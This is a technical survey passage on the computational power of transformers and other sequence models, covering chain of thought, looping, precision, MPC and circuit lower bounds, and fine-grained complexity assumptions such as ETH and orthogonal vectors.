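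Merrill and Sabharwal, and independently Li and colleagues, showed that transformers with polynomially many written tokens solve exactly the problems in P. Such a transformer can, for example, evaluate a circuit of any depth by writing down the value of each gate in turn. If NC is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, transformers that use only polynomial padding and polylogarithmic looping cannot solve some of these problems.

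Writing out steps can be slower than using a parallel method. A one-layer, causally masked transformer needs at least k written tokens to follow k hops, unless the product of its width, number of heads and bits per number is at least on the order of n/k⁶, where n is the input length. About k tokens are also enough. Pointer doubling follows 1,024 hops in 12 layers without writing any tokens. The lower bound on written tokens covers only one-layer models, and it is weak for inputs of ordinary length. For ten hops, n/k⁶ exceeds 1 only when the input is longer than a million tokens.

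Many proofs about chain of thought simulate a Turing machine and write at least one token for each of the machine's steps. The number of steps is a poor guide to real algorithms, because a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a distant memory cell. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* instead simulates a word RAM, a model in which a program can read or change any memory cell in one step. Each cell holds a word of w bits, where w is about log(n + t) for a program that runs for t steps.

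The written text is a log of memory changes, each consisting of an address and a new value. To read a cell, the network attends to the latest entry with that address. With w-bit words, an instruction takes O(w²) tokens, or O(w) if the program does not multiply or divide. Writing a w-bit word in a fixed alphabet takes on the order of w tokens, so O(w) is the best possible up to a constant factor.

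Sorting a million items takes about 20 million RAM steps with 25-bit words. Ignoring constants, the direct simulation writes about 500 million tokens, while going through a Turing machine could take 2 × 10¹³ tokens. Neither is a practical way to sort, but the direct simulation writes only about 25 tokens per RAM step.

This construction's width grows with the input. The paper also gives two variants with fixed weights and about log n bits per number. One feeds back vectors instead of tokens, and the other adds a linear recurrent layer.

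### Exchanging written tokens for loops

Chain of thought and looping both add sequential steps, and to some extent one can replace the other. Saunshi and colleagues constructed a looped transformer that reproduces m steps of a chain of thought in m passes. But Le and colleagues point out that this transformer also uses m additional token positions, a wider representation and more heads, so looping alone does not explain the result.

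Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, show how repeating a block reduces the number of tokens a network writes when its learned weights do not grow. The network imitates a machine that keeps its memory in queues. In each step, the machine takes a symbol from the front of every queue and appends a new one at the back. Each pass through the block carries out one step of the machine, and the network runs the block L times per token, so it writes one token for every L steps.

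Pass l can read only what earlier tokens stored during their own pass l. In one of Zhou and Lu's examples, L is 3 and the queue holds seven symbols, so the machine always reads the symbol it appended six steps before. Six steps span two tokens, so the symbol is stored under the same pass number and the network can read it. The written tokens show the machine after steps 6, 9 and 12, but not after steps 7 and 8.

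This divides both the number of written tokens and the span of text the network must attend to by L, up to a limit that depends on the machine's memory. The total number of passes stays the same, so the number of written tokens no longer measures how many sequential steps the network took. The proof assumes that the input is already in the network's stored keys and values, and does not count the computation needed to put it there.

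The table compares the methods for uniform transformers with about log n bits per number.

| Method | Sequential steps | Parallel room | Known power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth only | constant | n tokens | at most TC0 |
| Polynomial padding | constant | $n^k$ tokens | exactly TC0 |
| O(log n) loops | O(log n) | n tokens | includes all regular languages |
| Polynomial padding and $O((\log n)^d)$ loops | $O((\log n)^d)$ | $n^k$ tokens | exactly $\text{TC}^d$ |
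| Polynomially many written tokens | one pass per token | one new token per pass | exactly P |

The table leaves out randomness. A model that samples its tokens can make random choices. Xu and Sato (2026) show that, under certain assumptions, these choices give chain of thought an advantage over deterministic loops in approximate counting and sampling.

### Which assumptions change the results

Svete and colleagues show that padded transformers with $O((\log n)^d)$ loops recognise only $\text{AC}^d$, instead of $\text{TC}^d$, when each number has a constant number of bits. A majority gate has to count its inputs, and a count stored in a fixed number of bits soon reaches its maximum. An AND gate only needs to detect whether any input is false, and an OR gate whether any input is true.

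Even polynomial width does not make up for constant precision, but constant width is enough when precision is logarithmic. The only other condition is the usual one that a token has enough bits to encode its position.

At constant precision, what a network can compute also depends on how it handles overflow. London and Kanade assume that a sum stays at the maximum value when it gets too large. If it wrapped around to the other end of the range instead, attention could count modulo a fixed number, and the network could compute functions outside AC0.

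Uniformity matters only at constant depth. There, a single set of weights for all input lengths gives FO-uniform TC0, while weights that a logarithmic-memory machine generates for each length give L-uniform TC0, which may be larger. With log n loops, both kinds of weights give the same class, because circuits of logarithmic depth can do the generating machine's work. It also doesn't matter whether the network repeats one block or has separate weights in every layer, as long as a logarithmic-memory machine can generate the weights.

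With about log n bits of precision, softmax attention can do everything average-hard attention can, provided its sharpness may depend on the input length. Svete and colleagues leave open whether a single set of weights can do this for all input lengths. Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a softmax transformer with fixed weights that simulates any Turing machine, but it writes exponentially many tokens and needs precision proportional to the machine's running time.

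"About log n bits" can also mean several times log n. To look up positions using the same weights for every input length, Merrill and Sabharwal in effect represent position z by the vector (z, 1), scaled to length 1. Inner products distinguish these vectors, as they do the points on a circle in pointer doubling, but for neighbouring positions near one million the inner product is only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ below 1. Storing that difference takes about 80 bits, which is four times log n. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring positions become indistinguishable after about 60 tokens.

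*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids such small differences. In its simulation of Turing machines, tokens carry only the numbers −1, 0 and 1 before the conversion to softmax, and positions are in binary, so attention scores are either equal or differ by a reasonable amount. For a million tokens, a difference of 16 between the best score and the rest keeps the error below ¼, and a small perceptron then restores every value to −1, 0 or 1.

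The lower-precision network is larger. A high-precision network can find the position of the machine's head in one layer by averaging all the head's movements so far. Brösamle and Eckstein's network instead writes the position out in binary from time to time, adds the latest movements layer by layer, and finds the last change to a memory cell by binary search. Its depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the running time. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

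Rounding even helps Zhou and Lu's construction. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of −256 rounds to exactly zero, so softmax becomes hard attention at any input length when the highest attention score leads the others by at least 256.

Of the two ways of simulating a Turing machine, one suggests that a network that fails on long chains of thought needs more bits per number, and the other that it needs more layers and width. Brösamle and Eckstein tested both remedies by training small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out every step of a standard search algorithm. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the failure.

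Six layers were also enough when the model regularly replaced its written steps with a summary of the current state, which kept the context short. This fits the theory, in which the size of the network with these summaries depends on the algorithm's memory use instead of its running time. But the experiment cannot rule out that deeper networks are just easier to train on this task.

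## Proving that fewer layers cannot suffice

Brösamle and Eckstein's six-layer models failed on long Sudoku solutions, but this does not prove that six layers are too few, because training may have missed weights that work. An impossibility proof has to cover all possible weights at once:

$$\forall T \text{ with } L \text{ layers} \;\; \exists x: \quad T(x) \ne f(x).$$

Nobody can check every shallow network, so the usual method is to show that one that solved the task could be turned into, for example, a fast MPC protocol, a shallow circuit or a short conversation between two people, and then to argue that this protocol, circuit or conversation cannot exist. Researchers can often prove this last step for conversations, but they mostly have to assume it for protocols and for circuits with majority gates.

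### Running a transformer on a cluster

Theorem 3.4 of Sanford and colleagues is the reverse of their simulation of MPC protocols. Take a transformer with n tokens, L layers, and H heads of width m, where $mH = O(n^{\delta})$. For every constant δ′ between δ and 1, some MPC protocol computes the same output with

$$O(n^2) \text{ machines}, \qquad s = O(n^{\delta'}) \text{ words each}, \qquad O\!\left(\frac{L}{\delta'-\delta}\right) \text{ rounds}.$$

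The transformer can have any mask, and the functions it applies to each token can be arbitrary.

The protocol has a token machine for each token, which computes that token's queries, keys and values. It also has an inner-product machine for each of the n² pairs of tokens, which computes that pair's attention score. Propagation machines carry the vectors to the inner-product machines and combine the results into softmax averages.

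Most of the rounds go into copying queries and adding up the results. Each query has to reach n inner-product machines, but a machine can send only s words per round. Suppose there are a million tokens with ten numbers each, and every machine has room for 1,000 words. A token machine can then send its query to about 100 others in one round. Each of those can send it to 100 more, so a million machines have a copy after three rounds. Machines then add up the weighted values about 100 vectors at a time, which takes about three more rounds, so a layer takes about six. In general, the number of copies grows by a factor of $n^{\delta'-\delta}$ per round, which explains the $1/(\delta'-\delta)$ in the theorem.

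This cluster would have a trillion inner-product machines, but a lower bound on depth depends only on the number of rounds.

### One cycle or two

The lower bound comes from a graph that is either a single cycle through all n vertices or two cycles of n/2 vertices each. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, and the edges arrive in no particular order. If a machine holds 1,000 random edges of a million-vertex cycle, on average only one pair of them shares a vertex, so its part of the input looks the same either way.

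Repeatedly linking vertices to their neighbours' neighbours distinguishes one cycle from two in about log n steps, or 20 for a million vertices. The one-versus-two-cycles conjecture is that every MPC protocol needs at least a constant times log n rounds, even with polynomially many machines, if each has only $n^{\delta}$ words of memory for some δ < 1.

Now suppose that a transformer of width well below n could decide in L layers whether a graph is connected. Running it on the cluster would distinguish one cycle from two in O(L) rounds. If the conjecture is true, L must therefore be at least a constant times log n. Corollary 3.5 of Sanford and colleagues extends this to graphs whose components have diameter at most D:

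$$\text{if } D \ge n^{\varepsilon} \text{ and } mH = O(D^{1-\varepsilon}), \quad\text{then}\quad L = \Omega(\log D).$$

When D is much smaller than n, one can use cycles of about 2D vertices and pad the rest of the input without changing the answer, for example by attaching extra vertices to one vertex of a cycle. The condition $D \ge n^{\varepsilon}$ keeps the number of machines polynomial in the size of the cycles, so the conjecture still applies. The width has to stay below D because a single token that could hold a whole cycle might be enough to determine the answer.

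The bound matches the O(log D) layers of the construction for connected components, up to a constant factor. That factor could be large, because the conjecture does not specify a constant. A lower bound of 0.05 log₂ n would be consistent with the conjecture and would require only one layer for a million vertices.

The same conjecture implies that pointer doubling is close to optimal. Suppose a graph is either two cycles of k vertices each or one cycle of 2k vertices. A walk of k steps returns to its start in the first case and ends on the opposite side of the cycle in the second, so following k hops can distinguish the two if the graph is written as a string. Pointers in the k-hop task lead only backwards, so a natural encoding repeats the list of edges for every hop, which takes about k² tokens. This fits the range of Corollary 4.3, in which k is a power of n no greater than √n. Under the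 conjecture, a causally masked transformer with $mH = O(k^{1-\varepsilon})$ needs Ω(log k) layers to solve the task.

Transformers and MPC can simulate each other, but these simulations do not make them equivalent. Theorem 3.1 turns a cluster with fewer than n machines into a transformer with n tokens, while Theorem 3.4 turns a transformer with n tokens into a cluster with about n² machines. Applying Theorem 3.4 and then Theorem 3.1 therefore turns a transformer with n tokens into one with about n² tokens. The theorems leave open whether some problems are easy for n² machines but hard for n tokens.

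Polynomially more machines probably help. Schneider and Werthmann compare MPC with a related model that has one machine per vertex and total bandwidth smaller by a factor of slightly more than n⁰. They show that this model cannot in general solve the same yes-or-no problems with only polylogarithmically more rounds, unless every problem in NC has circuits of nearly linear size. Their result assumes local computations take polynomial time.

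### The circuit ceiling

Circuits give a different kind of bound. Constant-depth circuits can carry out every operation in a layer, but averaging over n tokens with log n bits per number takes majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the resulting ceilings for transformers of constant depth:

| Attention | Bits per number | Solves only problems in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | any number | AC0 |
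| Softmax or average-hard | constant | AC0 |
| Softmax or average-hard | about log n | TC0 |

The first two rows lead to unconditional impossibility results. Researchers proved in the 1980s that AC0 does not contain majority, so these transformers cannot decide whether most of their input bits are 1, whatever their weights.

The third row needs an assumption. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, constant-depth transformers with log n bits of precision cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas or compose long lists of permutations of five objects. If the two classes are equal, the TC0 upper bound does not rule out either task. For connectivity, it is enough to assume that TC0 is smaller than L, which is a weaker assumption. A softmax transformer that writes O(log n) tokens before answering is still limited to TC0. The bound is tight for transformers of polynomial width, which can solve every problem in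 TC0 at constant depth.

The circuit argument allows any polynomial width, even n², but requires the functions applied to each token to have constant-depth circuits, whereas the MPC argument allows arbitrary functions but requires a width well below n. The circuit argument, which assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, shows only that the depth must grow with n and doesn't rule out log log n layers. The MPC argument, which assumes the cycle conjecture, gives the rate of growth for connectivity. It gives no growing lower bound for composing permutations, because MPC can do that in a constant number of rounds.

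### Counting the bits that cross a cut

Bounds from communication complexity need no assumption of this kind. Suppose a transformer receives n bits, then a token containing a number i, then an end marker, and must output the i-th bit there. Two layers of constant width can do this. The first layer copies i to the end marker's position, and the second uses it to look up the bit.

To see why one layer must be very wide, imagine that Alice holds the n bits and Bob holds the last two tokens. The end marker is always the same, so Alice knows its query. For each head, she adds up what her tokens contribute to the weighted sum of values and to the softmax denominator, and sends Bob these m + 1 numbers. Bob adds the contributions of his two tokens, divides, and computes the output.

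Alice's message does not depend on i. Bob can therefore use the same message to find the output for every possible i, which gives him all n bits. A message that determines n arbitrary bits must be at least n bits long, so with p bits per number,

$$H(m+1)\,p \;\ge\; n.$$

For a million bits and 20-bit numbers, H(m + 1) must be at least 50,000. This holds even if the functions applied to each token are arbitrary. A version of the argument with more than two parties gives the bound on the number of written tokens for one-layer models in the k-hop task.

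The communication argument breaks down at the second layer. By then each of Alice's tokens may have read Bob's, and computing what each one read takes a separate exchange. For n tokens, this can take more communication than sending the whole input. A causal mask stops earlier tokens from reading later ones, which makes a bound easier to prove. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) uses this to prove the first unconditional bound for masked transformers with several layers. For every constant L, an L-layer network needs a width (here, heads × numbers per head × bits per number) of at least some power of n to compose L functions given in its input, while L + 1 layers can do it with a much smaller width.

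The exponent of n depends on L. The theorem does not limit wider networks or networks whose depth grows with n. It also does not contradict pointer doubling, which can follow L hops in about log L layers. Chen, Peng and Wu arrange the input so that a masked network cannot combine the functions early. Without the mask, exponentially fewer layers are enough.

Proving a similar bound for unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, because it would imply a bound for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. An attention head with equal weights gives a token this count, and an arbitrary function can compute the gate's output from it. A standard proof method fixes most inputs of a circuit at random until the circuit becomes trivial. This works on AND gates, since a single 0 determines their output,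 but not on parity gates, which still compute parity (or its opposite) on the remaining inputs.

### Why the assumptions resist proof

Roughgarden and colleagues proved unconditionally that connectivity takes at least on the order of log n / log s rounds of MPC, which is only a constant when s is $n^{\delta}$. A better bound is hard to prove because, as they showed by simulating circuits, a constant number of rounds is enough for every problem in NC1, given enough machines. Proving that some problem in P needs more than a constant number would therefore show that NC1 is smaller than P, which is a long-standing open question.

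This barrier also applies to transformers because, by the forward simulation, a constant number of layers of width $n^{\varepsilon}$ can solve every problem in NC1, given enough blank tokens and arbitrary token functions. Proving that some problem in P needs more such layers as $n$ grows would therefore settle the same open question.

Nanongkai and Scquizzato showed that the cycle conjecture is equivalent to a broader statement, that MPC cannot solve every problem in L in fewer than about log n rounds. One direction is easy to prove. An algorithm can distinguish one cycle from two by walking from any vertex and counting its steps until it returns. It only has to remember its position, the previous vertex, the starting point and the count, so the problem is in L. If MPC could solve every problem in L in fewer rounds, it could therefore solve the cycle problem in fewer rounds too.

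The other direction uses the graph of a logarithmic-memory machine's configurations, as the padded, looped transformers did. MPC can write out this graph in a constant number of rounds and turn the question of whether the machine accepts into one about cycles. A fast protocol for cycles would therefore speed up every logarithmic-memory algorithm. This is a good reason to believe the conjecture, but it also makes the conjecture harder to prove, because a proof would also show that NC1 is smaller than L.

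For TC0 and NC1, the known bounds are a long way from a separation. According to *TC0 wires*, an online entry on the problem, the best bound for parity is that a circuit of threshold gates with depth d needs at least about

$$n^{1+c^{-d}} \text{ wires}, \qquad c \approx 2.41.$$

For a million bits, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 2.7 million wires at depth 3 but only 1.002 million at depth 10. Parity is in TC0, so no bound for parity could separate TC0 from NC1. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that proving the same formula for one of the hardest problems in NC1, for every c above 1 and all sufficiently large depths, would separate them. With c = 1.1, the formula gives about 200 million wires for a million bits at depth 10.

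TC0 also seems to contain pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Many lower-bound proofs identify an easily tested property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. For TC0, testing for such a property would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, so if TC0 does contain pseudorandom functions, a proof has to work in some other way.

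### Where the assumptions stand

Whether TC0 equals NC1 was open in August 2026. Neither this question nor the cycle conjecture appears to have been settled by early December, despite the many AI proofs published that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists theoretical computer science results from OpenAI's October release, contains no separation of TC0 from NC1 and no bound on MPC rounds. It includes a proof that L = RL = BPL, meaning that random choices do not let logarithmic-space algorithms solve more problems. A fast protocol for the cycle problem would therefore also speed up randomised logarithmic-space algorithms.

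AI systems have also begun to prove lower bounds that had seemed out of reach. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two such proofs from November: one that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP) and one that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Both concern algebraic computation, and neither separates TC0 from NC1.

The matrix multiplication paper also has a superlinear lower bound for checking whether a list contains a repeated element. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends this bound to circuits of two-input gates. Even the extended bound does not separate the classes, because a constant-depth circuit can solve the problem by comparing all pairs of elements at once.

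The larger P versus NP question was still open on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there were no good approaches to it. Proving P ≠ NP would not by itself settle either assumption, since both concern classes inside P.

### Attention time and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The n² inner-product machines in Theorem 3.4 compute every attention score. Other impossibility results address whether any algorithm can avoid this much work. They give lower bounds on the running time of a single layer, not on the number of layers. In 2023, for example, Alman and Song showed that approximating attention takes nearly quadratic time when the entries of the queries and keys are large enough, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about satisfiability.

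The orthogonal-vectors problem links attention to satisfiability. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, it asks whether some vector from the first list is orthogonal to some vector from the second, meaning that they never have a 1 in the same place. To solve this with attention, we use the first list as queries and the second list, multiplied by −40, as keys, each with the value 1. An orthogonal pair scores 0, and every other pair scores −40 or less. We also add a dummy key that always scores −20 and has the value 0. With a million vectors in each list, a query with an orthogonal partner receives an average of almost 1, and any other query receives at most about 0.002. An algorithm that computed attention in $n^{1.9}$ steps would therefore solve orthogonal vectors in about the same time.

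Satisfiability reduces to orthogonal vectors in turn. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives a small example, which in simpler notation reads:

$$(a \vee y) \wedge (\neg a \vee z) \wedge (b \vee \neg y).$$

One half of the variables is a and b, and the other half is y and z. Each assignment to one half becomes a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Setting a to false and b to true gives (1, 0, 0), and setting y to true and z to false gives (0, 1, 1). These vectors are orthogonal, so the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause.

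A formula with 40 variables yields two lists of about a million vectors each. In general, v variables yield lists of length $2^{v/2}$, so solving orthogonal vectors in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps would solve satisfiability in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)v}$ steps. This would contradict SETH, under which for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which satisfiability takes more than $2^{(1-\varepsilon)v}$ steps. Under the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), satisfiability for formulas with three literals per clause takes at least $2^{cv}$ steps for some constant c > 0.

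In late October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(v \log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}$$

for every fixed clause length. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than v, which is enough to refute ETH, and SETH falls with it because it implies ETH. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

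The new algorithms would not speed up solving any formula that anyone could write down. Ignoring constants, the exponent would drop below v at about 65,000 variables. But Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the faster version of its algorithm is an exhaustive search for inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the version in OpenAI's main text, the threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. In *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Voss (2026) puts the threshold for Anthropic's algorithm at more than $10^{10000}$ variables.

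The refutation of ETH does not affect the depth bounds, which do not depend on it. Bounds on attention's running time that assume SETH now rest on a false assumption, although they may still be true. Many other results based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with a hypothesis from 1990 that satisfiability cannot be solved in $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant ε > 0. This hypothesis does not support the quadratic bound for attention, because a faster attention algorithm would give a satisfiability algorithm whose exponent is still proportional to v, which the hypothesis allows.

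### What still supports a quadratic bound

The quadratic bound still holds under the orthogonal-vectors conjecture instead of SETH. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the orthogonal-vectors problem in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for vectors with c log n entries. The reduction to attention above needs no other assumption. Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture is still open. Satisfiability reduces to orthogonal vectors, but no known reduction in the other direction would turn the new satisfiability algorithms into faster algorithms for orthogonal vectors. The best known algorithm for orthogonal vectors takes $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$ steps, and the exponent approaches 2 as c grows.

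One satisfiability hypothesis still supports a weaker version of the conjecture. The reduction from satisfiability works for clauses of any length, whereas the new algorithms need a fixed length. Brunner and colleagues note that it remains open whether formulas with unrestricted clauses can be solved in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)v}$ steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses. If they cannot, then no algorithm solves orthogonal vectors in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, times a polynomial in the number of entries per vector. This is weaker than the conjecture because the vectors may have many more than c log n entries. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives a similar barrier for vectors with slightly more than log² n entries, but it relies on a new assumption about satisfiability that researchers have had little time to test.

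Other conjectures of this kind were refuted the same autumn. Researchers had conjectured that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes nearly $n^2$ steps, but Chukhin describes an algorithm that solves it in $O(n^{1.9992})$. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another popular conjecture and gives faster algorithms for some variants of orthogonal vectors with more than two lists. Both results are reasons to trust the two-list conjecture less than researchers did a year earlier, though neither refutes it.

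Chukhin also proves the conjecture unconditionally for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, when the number of entries per vector is a sufficiently high power of log n. Such circuits need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates. This does not yet give a bound for attention, because these circuits cannot compute the averages that softmax attention uses.

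## Which other architectures can run the same algorithms

If softmax attention needs nearly n² steps per layer, an architecture that runs the same parallel algorithms in as few layers but with less computation would be preferable. Graph networks, recurrent networks and simplified forms of attention all use less computation. They differ from transformers mainly in how information can move between positions, so the proofs about them again draw on distributed computing and communication complexity.

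### Messages along the edges of a graph

A message-passing graph neural network takes a graph as input and keeps a vector of m numbers for each vertex. In each layer, every vertex receives a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and computes its new vector from the sum. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) matches these networks with two older models of distributed computing, LOCAL and CONGEST. In both models, each vertex is a computer with its own identifying number, and the computers work in synchronised rounds and communicate only along the graph's edges. LOCAL allows messages of any length, while CONGEST limits each message to b bits.

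Graph networks match LOCAL exactly if their width is unlimited and their message and update functions can be any computable functions. For every LOCAL algorithm, some graph network goes through the same states layer by layer, and every such network has a matching LOCAL algorithm. Summing the messages loses no information, because each sender can use its own part of the vector. After as many rounds as the graph's diameter, every vertex can hold a description of the whole graph, so a network of that depth can compute any computable function of a connected graph.

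With limited width, the result holds in only one direction. A CONGEST computer can simulate a vertex of the network if its neighbours send it their vectors and identifiers, in messages of about m log n bits. A problem that needs d rounds with messages of this size therefore needs at least d layers of width m.

Loukas used this to carry over a CONGEST bound that Sarma and colleagues had proved in 2012. Some edges of a graph are marked, and the network must decide whether the marked edges alone connect all the vertices. On the worst graphs with n vertices, this takes at least about $\sqrt{n/m}/\log n$ layers. Sanford and colleagues restate the bound for a graph with N edges as

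$$L\sqrt{m} = \tilde\Omega(N^{1/4}),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The exponent is ¼ instead of ½ because n vertices can have up to about n² edges.

The hard graphs consist of about √n long paths and a shallow tree that joins them, so any two vertices are only about log n steps apart and distance is not the obstacle. The answer depends on marks at both ends of the paths, so about √n bits have to travel either the whole length of the paths or through the few edges near the top of the tree.

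A transformer can ignore the unmarked edges and use the construction for connected components, which takes O(log N) layers of width $N^{\varepsilon}$. A graph network of that width needs about $N^{1/4-\varepsilon/2}$ layers. The transformer avoids the bottleneck because any token can attend to any other, even if no edge connects them in the graph.

The gap appears only on very large graphs. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million vertices and a width of 100 is about five layers, fewer than log₂ n, which is 20. For a trillion vertices and the same width, the bound is about 2,500 layers, while log₂ n is 40.

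Loukas also trained 240 graph networks to detect four-vertex cycles in graphs with 8 to 44 vertices. Networks of the same size became less accurate as the graphs grew, and on the largest graphs even the best stayed below 80 per cent. This trend agrees with the theory, but the bound does not explain the failures because all the networks satisfied it. For graphs with n vertices, the bound requires depth times width to be about √n/log n, which is roughly 1 when n is 44, and the smallest network had a depth times width of 10.

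### Pointer chasing

The lower bounds for networks that read a sequence come from a game called pointer chasing. Each of k players has a table that assigns a partner to each of q items. Everyone knows the starting item. Looking up that item in the first table, then the result in the second, and so on, gives an answer of yes or no. In each round, the players take turns writing an s-bit message on a shared blackboard, in order from the player with the last table to the player with the first.

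This order is the worst possible because in the first round, only the player with the first table knows which entry matters, and that player speaks last. The player with the second table can respond only in the second round, so the game takes k rounds with short messages. The players could instead finish in one round by sending their whole tables. Sepehr Assadi and Vishvajeet N proved in 2021 that no strategy in between is much better. With fewer than k rounds, s must be at least on the order of q/k⁵, even if the players can make random choices and give the wrong answer a third of the time.

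Sanford and colleagues turn the game into a k-hop task, in which a model follows k look-ups through its own input. Suppose the first table takes a to d and b to c, the second takes c to e and d to f, and the third takes e to "yes" and f to "no". The players write the tables in reverse order, followed by the starting item:

e yes f no c e d f a d b c a

The letter a appears before its final occurrence, followed by d. Before that, f follows d and "no" follows f, so the three-hop answer is "no". A text of n tokens can hold k tables of about n/(2k) entries each, so the bound on s becomes n/k⁶.

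Now suppose that a recurrent network with L layers solves the k-hop task. Each layer reads from left to right and has a memory of m bits. At every position, its output and its new memory depend only on the old memory and on the output of the layer below. The players can run this network together:

1. The player with the last table, whose tokens come first in the text, runs the first layer on them and writes the resulting memory on the blackboard.
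2. The next player loads this memory, runs the layer on the next part of the text, and writes down the new memory. The others follow in turn.
3. All players now know the first layer's outputs for their own tokens, so in the second round they can run the second layer in the same way.

After L rounds, the last player knows the network's final output, which is the answer to the game. The players have used L rounds and messages of m bits, so

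$$L \ge k \quad\text{or}\quad m = \Omega(n/k^6).$$

The proof allows arbitrary functions in every layer and also covers state-space models such as Mamba, which compute the same outputs as a recurrent network. A transformer needs only ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers with a few numbers per token, so the comparison does not depend on any conjecture.

The difficulty comes from the reading direction. A recurrent network that read the text backwards could follow the chain with a single layer, because it would only have to remember the token it was looking for, the token it had just read and the number of hops left. A language model cannot do this when the question comes at the end of the text.

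### Summaries and windows

Similar arguments apply to two cheaper forms of attention. Kernel attention replaces the softmax weight between tokens i and j with an inner product φ(qᵢ)·ψ(kⱼ) of two vectors with m′ entries. Every token's output then depends on the same sum,

$$\sum_j \psi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top},$$

which the network needs to compute only once. For the same reason, each player can write down one partial sum per head, which takes mm′ numbers of p bits, and all players can then finish the layer by themselves. With H heads, kernel attention therefore needs at least k layers unless $mm'Hp = \Omega(n/k^6)$.

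In sliding-window attention, a token sees only the tokens within some distance w. The Longformer model also lets every token see each g-th token of the text. The players only have to share the tokens near their boundaries and the globally visible ones, so the model needs at least k layers unless

$$\left(w+\frac{n}{gk}\right)mHp = \Omega(n/k^6).$$

(The main text of the paper prints n/k² here, but the proof gives n/k⁶.)

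None of these bounds restricts networks of realistic size. For five hops in a text of a million tokens, n/k⁶ is only 64 bits.

### Fast attention that can still select

Attention that uses less compute can still follow hops quickly. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu and colleagues use hashing to find the nearby keys that each query attends to. Their hash functions are more likely to give nearby vectors the same code than distant ones. Each code has a bucket that stores the sum of its keys' values and the number of keys. For each query, the mechanism looks up the matching bucket in several hash tables, adds up the sums and divides by the total count.

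The running time depends on a parameter c, which determines how far beyond the target distance a key can be and still receive weight. Apart from the width and a logarithmic factor, the running time is about $n^{1+3/c^2}$, or $n^{1.03}$ for c = 10.

For a million tokens and c = 10, MPC can simulate fast attention on at most about 1.5 million machines, ignoring constants, while simulating standard attention takes a trillion. The number of rounds is still proportional to the number of layers. Fast attention can also simulate MPC protocols, so it matches MPC much more closely than standard transformers do.

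Fast attention can simulate kernel attention with a constant factor more layers. It also solves the k-hop task in O(log k) layers, so the task does not require all n² attention scores. The task does require a way for each token to select its source by content. A sliding window limits this selection by fixing the possible sources in advance, and kernel attention limits it by compressing the whole text into one summary.

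The width of the k-hop construction grows like a small power of n, whereas the width of pointer doubling stays constant. Gradient descent cannot train through the hashing step, so Liu and colleagues trained softmax networks and then converted them. The experiments are also small. On lists of 32 numbers, one converted layer made no errors in identifying which numbers could be paired with another to sum to a multiple of 37. On a single hop in strings of 100 letters, the error rate was still about 10 per cent with more than 32 hash tables, and using that many tables saves little work on such a short input.

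### Linear recurrent networks

An ordinary recurrent network has to process its tokens one after another, which makes it slow to train. Many recent recurrent language models use a linear update instead:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t.$$

Here $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current token but not on the state $S_{t-1}$. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form,

$$A_2(A_1S+b_1)+b_2 = (A_2A_1)S + (A_2b_1+b_2),$$

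so a parallel scan can combine n updates in about log n stages. Two nonlinear updates usually have no such short combined form.

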